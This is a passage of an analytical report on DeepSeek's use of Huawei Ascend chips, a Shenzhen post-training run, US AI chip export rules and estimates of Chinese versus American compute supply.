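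The paper also describes how closely Huawei fitted the model to the chip. Its engineers wrote a simulator of the hardware and used it to search about 10,000 possible designs. The best design had 61 layers, and the simulator predicted that it would train nearly 15 per cent faster than a version with 66. When Huawei trained the real model, a step took 17.2 seconds rather than the predicted 15.5. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that the same improvements raised a smaller model's MFU by 35 per cent relative to its starting value.

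The Shenzhen team had to take DeepSeek's design as it was. Even so, its estimated speed of about 300 tokens per second per die is higher than the roughly 240 per NPU that Huawei reached with Pangu Ultra MoE, even though DeepSeek's model requires more computation per token. The comparison is inexact, because Huawei designed Pangu Ultra MoE for the older 910B chip and the Shenzhen figure depends on the assumed batch size. But it suggests that a model designed elsewhere can now run on Ascend without a large loss of speed.

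The contrast also helps explain why DeepSeek reportedly failed to train its R2 model on Ascend, a report that Tom's Hardware cited against the June announcement. Huawei could pre-train models it had designed for its own chips, while an outside lab reportedly could not complete a run with its own design. If both accounts are right, the difficulty in 2025 lay largely in adapting outside designs and in the software available to outsiders. The Shenzhen run is good evidence of progress on that problem, though it was a much shorter job and had Huawei's help.

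There is still little public evidence about training the largest models on Chinese chips. In September 2026, 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) noted earlier reports of models with around a trillion parameters trained on Chinese chips, but no confirmed case at two trillion. The developers of the largest Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, had not advertised training them on Chinese chips. This suggests, though only weakly, that they used foreign chips, because a company that had managed without Nvidia would have good reason to publicise it.

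### DeepSeek's plans for training on Ascend

DeepSeek has a strong motive to move its training. *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), a leaked record of an investor meeting that the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻 published in July, quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that only a lack of computing power stops the company from training larger models. He also said that Nvidia's advantage from CUDA is eroding quickly, partly because AI can now write much of the code that a rival system needs. AuraKernel, the Shenzhen team's tuning agent, is a small example of this.

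TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the same meeting, adds that the available computing power could support only models on the order of ten billion parameters. Liang presumably meant parameters active for each token, since V4-Pro has 49 billion of those and 1.6 trillion in total. He also called the present a historic opportunity to replace foreign chips and, according to the headline, said Huawei could make Nvidia unnecessary within a year. Liang was speaking to prospective investors in a round that raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), so his forecast deserves some caution.

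By September, Liang had told investors that using more Chinese chips for training was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. 快科技 relayed another claim from The Information, that DeepSeek was training a model with two trillion parameters and intended to reach eight trillion later. 快科技 guessed that the smaller model was V4.1 Pro. Neither account establishes which chips DeepSeek was using for the two-trillion-parameter model.

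DeepSeek's releases since then mostly concern inference, but the Ascend kernel libraries of 30 September, which Shan and Patel describe, could also help with training. DeepSeek wrote most of V4's fused kernels in TileLang and used them in both large-scale training and its public service. With Ascend support in TileLang, DeepSeek's engineers can move such kernels to Huawei's chips without rewriting them in Huawei's own language, though they would still have to tune them.

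The next releases were for inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) covers the 20 October release of DeepInfer, the software behind DeepSeek's public service. DeepSeek's statement when it released its Ascend code for V4.1 Flash on 1 December also concerned inference rather than training. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek said its own operations had proved that Ascend could deliver inference to the highest standards.

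The largest reported purchase is also for inference. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT processors at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and has no current plan to train on them, according to a Bloomberg report that TechNode summarises.

This seems to conflict with the newspaper report of 3 November, which cites several industry sources for a plan to train V5, DeepSeek's next main model, on Ascend chips. Li (2026) writes in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the Ascend 950 would be the core hardware. Both reports can be true if DeepSeek uses a different cluster for training, or if its plans changed between them. Huawei designed the 950DT for both training and generating text, so DeepSeek could also move some of the Inner Mongolia chips from one job to the other.

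Training V5 on the Ascend 950 would be a much better test of pre-training than the Shenzhen run. An outside lab would be training a new model from random weights, presumably for months. The result would still be weak evidence about the 910C, because the 950 is a newer chip that Huawei designed to handle 8-bit floating-point numbers directly.

DeepSeek would also have to be clearer about V5 than it was about V4. A company could pre-train a model on Nvidia chips, fine-tune it on Ascend and truthfully announce that it had used Ascend for training. To show that it had pre-trained V5 on Ascend, DeepSeek would need to publish how many of the pre-training tokens the Ascend chips processed, how many chips it used, and how often it had to restart the job or return to an earlier copy of the model.

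## What the result means for export controls and chip supply

The United States limits Chinese companies' purchases of AI chips to slow their training of advanced models. Whether the Shenzhen run is evidence against that policy depends largely on how many chips Huawei can make.

### The US rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, sorts AI chips mainly by memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand.

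The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sales of more powerful chips face a presumption of denial. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies for case-by-case review, but the B200, at about 40,000, does not. A 910C package has a TPP of about 12,000, so the best Nvidia chip that China may legally buy is still faster than the chip used in Shenzhen.

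A licence requires the exporter to show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and to ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that Washington raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time. The policy began with President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

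The easing covers only exports from the United States to users in China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world. That requirement dates from November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

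Until November, a Chinese company could get round these limits by renting Nvidia chips abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). BIS announced a rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres and exporters must now check their customers for Chinese ownership or control. Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on. The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for "super intelligence".

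Washington has not tightened every export control, however. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### What Chinese firms buy

China's own purchasing policy is harder to establish because most of the public evidence is press reports, sales figures and remarks by American officials. When BIS issued the January rule, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat partly to Beijing's push for self-reliance.

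The sales figures point to strong pressure but not a complete ban. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites estimates by the market research firm IDC that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86 per cent. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) also reports the resulting market shares. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers together had passed half of the market by July, but that Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models.

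### The argument that controls created a rival

Among those who think the controls have backfired, people in Shenzhen point to the run most directly. Feng quotes the city government's hope that the run "will help enhance the self-reliance of China's AI industry chain", and describes Chinese chipmakers as moving from inference to training as US sanctions tighten. AI Proem had already argued that the controls push Chinese labs to build their own system. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, draws on a *New York Times* report that Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, is now central to China's AI effort.

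Kessler made a version of this argument in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the January rule, saying that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is presumably that engineers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them. The Shenzhen team instead wrote kernels for Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek has since published more.

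The run supports the claim that Ascend chips can substitute for restricted American chips in post-training. It is weaker evidence that the export controls caused that substitute to exist, because Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. Chinese governments would probably have supported the chip industry without the controls. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Gerard DiPippo of RAND, who expects that support to continue even if China's economy stays weak.

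The 910C also appears to contain more foreign parts than the announcement implied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, cites a teardown that found processor dies made by TSMC of Taiwan and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Nobody has published a teardown of the chips in the Shenzhen cluster, but if they were typical, the run showed that Chinese software and system design can make good use of partly foreign chips.

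### The argument that controls work through quantity

Supporters of the controls argue from production figures rather than from any one training run. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which favors keeping the controls, says Huawei "is not a rising competitor" and estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip speed and total computing power produced. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists export controls among the reasons that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind their competitors.

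If the Shenzhen run used about 512 packages, it used less than six hours of Huawei's average output in 2025. A run of that size tests software, but not whether Huawei makes enough chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* lists software and manufacturing as China's two main obstacles. The Shenzhen result fits the article's prediction that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for training but could use domestic ones at a higher cost.

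Better software can make up for some of the missing chips. The Shenzhen team made its system 2.93 times faster, so one cluster could do the work of nearly three running at the original speed. But such gains are limited, because another improvement of the same size would bring the reported utilization to its maximum of 100 per cent. A chip shortage can last as long as factories are unable to make enough chips.

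### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI converts each company's output into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic rate, called H100-equivalents.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 (estimate) | 880,000 | 23 million |

By this measure, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. The 2025 figure agrees with an earlier SemiAnalysis projection of 805,000. The 2026 figure may be too high. If IDC's count is right, Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of the year to reach 1.5 million, over 60 per cent more than in the first half. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September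 that supply could not keep up with demand. The schedule for DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia also depends on Huawei's production capacity, according to TechNode.

Export controls limit Huawei's chip supply partly by barring SMIC, its main Chinese manufacturer, from buying the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. For a while, Huawei got around this by using TSMC dies. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million of them. The 910Cs and older 910Bs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 contain about 2.4 million dies, so the stockpile could have supplied them all, though SMIC probably made some.

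Now that Huawei depends more on SMIC, it makes smaller dies. Each of the 910C's two dies measures about 665 square millimetres, and each of the Ascend 950's about 400. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is

yield = e^(−A·D)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, 14 per cent of the larger dies would work and 30 per cent of the smaller ones. The price is a slower chip. In H100-equivalents, the 950 comes to about 0.5 and the 910C to 0.76.

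### The memory bottleneck

Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit at present. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Chinese companies have only begun to make it, so Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the memory that Huawei could find for each chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
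|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the total is the 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing prompts and has half the memory bandwidth of a 910C. It would be a poor replacement for the 910C in a run like Shenzhen's, where many kernels spent most of their time moving data. Of the 750,000 chips with faster memory, about two-thirds depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year.

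Even the Chinese part of the HBM supply is uncertain. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume, although Huawei is shipping its own without naming the source. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output of computing power could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes in 2028 would raise that only to about 11 per cent. These forecasts depend on how fast CXMT expands, which outsiders can't observe well.

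### China's total against America's

Huawei's output understates China's computing power, because Chinese firms also use chips from Nvidia and other domestic makers. IDC counted about 2 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, which allows a rough estimate for the whole country. If each had matched an H100, which overstates the Ascends' performance, their combined computing power would equal about 17 per cent of Nvidia's estimated output for half a year. Smuggled and rented chips would raise China's share. Nvidia's output is also an imperfect measure of American computing power, because Nvidia sells some of its chips abroad and American companies such as Google also have their own.

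Individual data centres show a similar gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, and sales records to estimate which chips it holds. They estimate that it has about 105,000 working 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). The campus is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. All 907,000 of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March would equal about 690,000 H100s, roughly 60 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power.

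The shortage does not rule out pre-training a model like V4-Pro. At the Shenzhen team's speed, that would take about 7,000 packages for three months, and Horinger has 15 times as many. Somala and Bye estimate that frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, and matching the rated performance of 50,000 Nvidia B200s would take about 164,000 910Cs. The quantity argument is therefore strongest for the largest models, and for running many experiments and serving millions of users, which require the same chips as training.

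### Adapting open models with a mid-sized cluster

The run's clearest practical consequence is that organisations that will never pre-train a large model may be able to post-train one on 910Cs. By March 2026, Huawei had sold enough of these chips for about 1,770 clusters of 512 packages. Most are in use for other work, but a university, state laboratory or large company could plausibly get one such cluster for the 11 hours or few days that a run like this takes. V4-Flash needs fewer chips, and the Shenzhen team fine-tuned it on 64 packages. An organisation would also need good engineers and either the team's unpublished kernels or comparable ones.

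Users can adapt the model on Ascend chips regardless of which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training. If DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells, as US officials allege, everyone who downloaded the weights benefits from those chips, and export officers cannot reverse that. The November rule won't stop users from adapting the model either, because a group with its own Ascend cluster doesn't need to rent Nvidia chips abroad. That group could even be a military institute that American companies are not allowed to supply.

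Chip controls were never likely to prevent people from customising open models, since adapters already let them do so with much less hardware than full-parameter training requires. Full-parameter training on Ascend chips lets them do more, especially if they want to teach a model a lot of new material. To stop such customisation, a government would have to prevent developers from publishing weights, and Washington has no direct power over what DeepSeek publishes.

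Export controls aimed at frontier training remain mostly effective, because someone still has to pre-train the model. If a chip shortage delays DeepSeek's next release or makes it smaller, everyone who adapts DeepSeek's models will have a weaker starting point. They could switch to another company's open model, but they would then depend on that company's chip supply and its willingness to publish its models.

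The run needed few chips partly because the Shenzhen recipe used continued pre-training and fine-tuning. Large-scale reinforcement learning can take far more computing power, and a lab that wants to compete at the frontier needs many chips for it. Export controls can therefore slow such a lab's post-training, even though they could not prevent this run.
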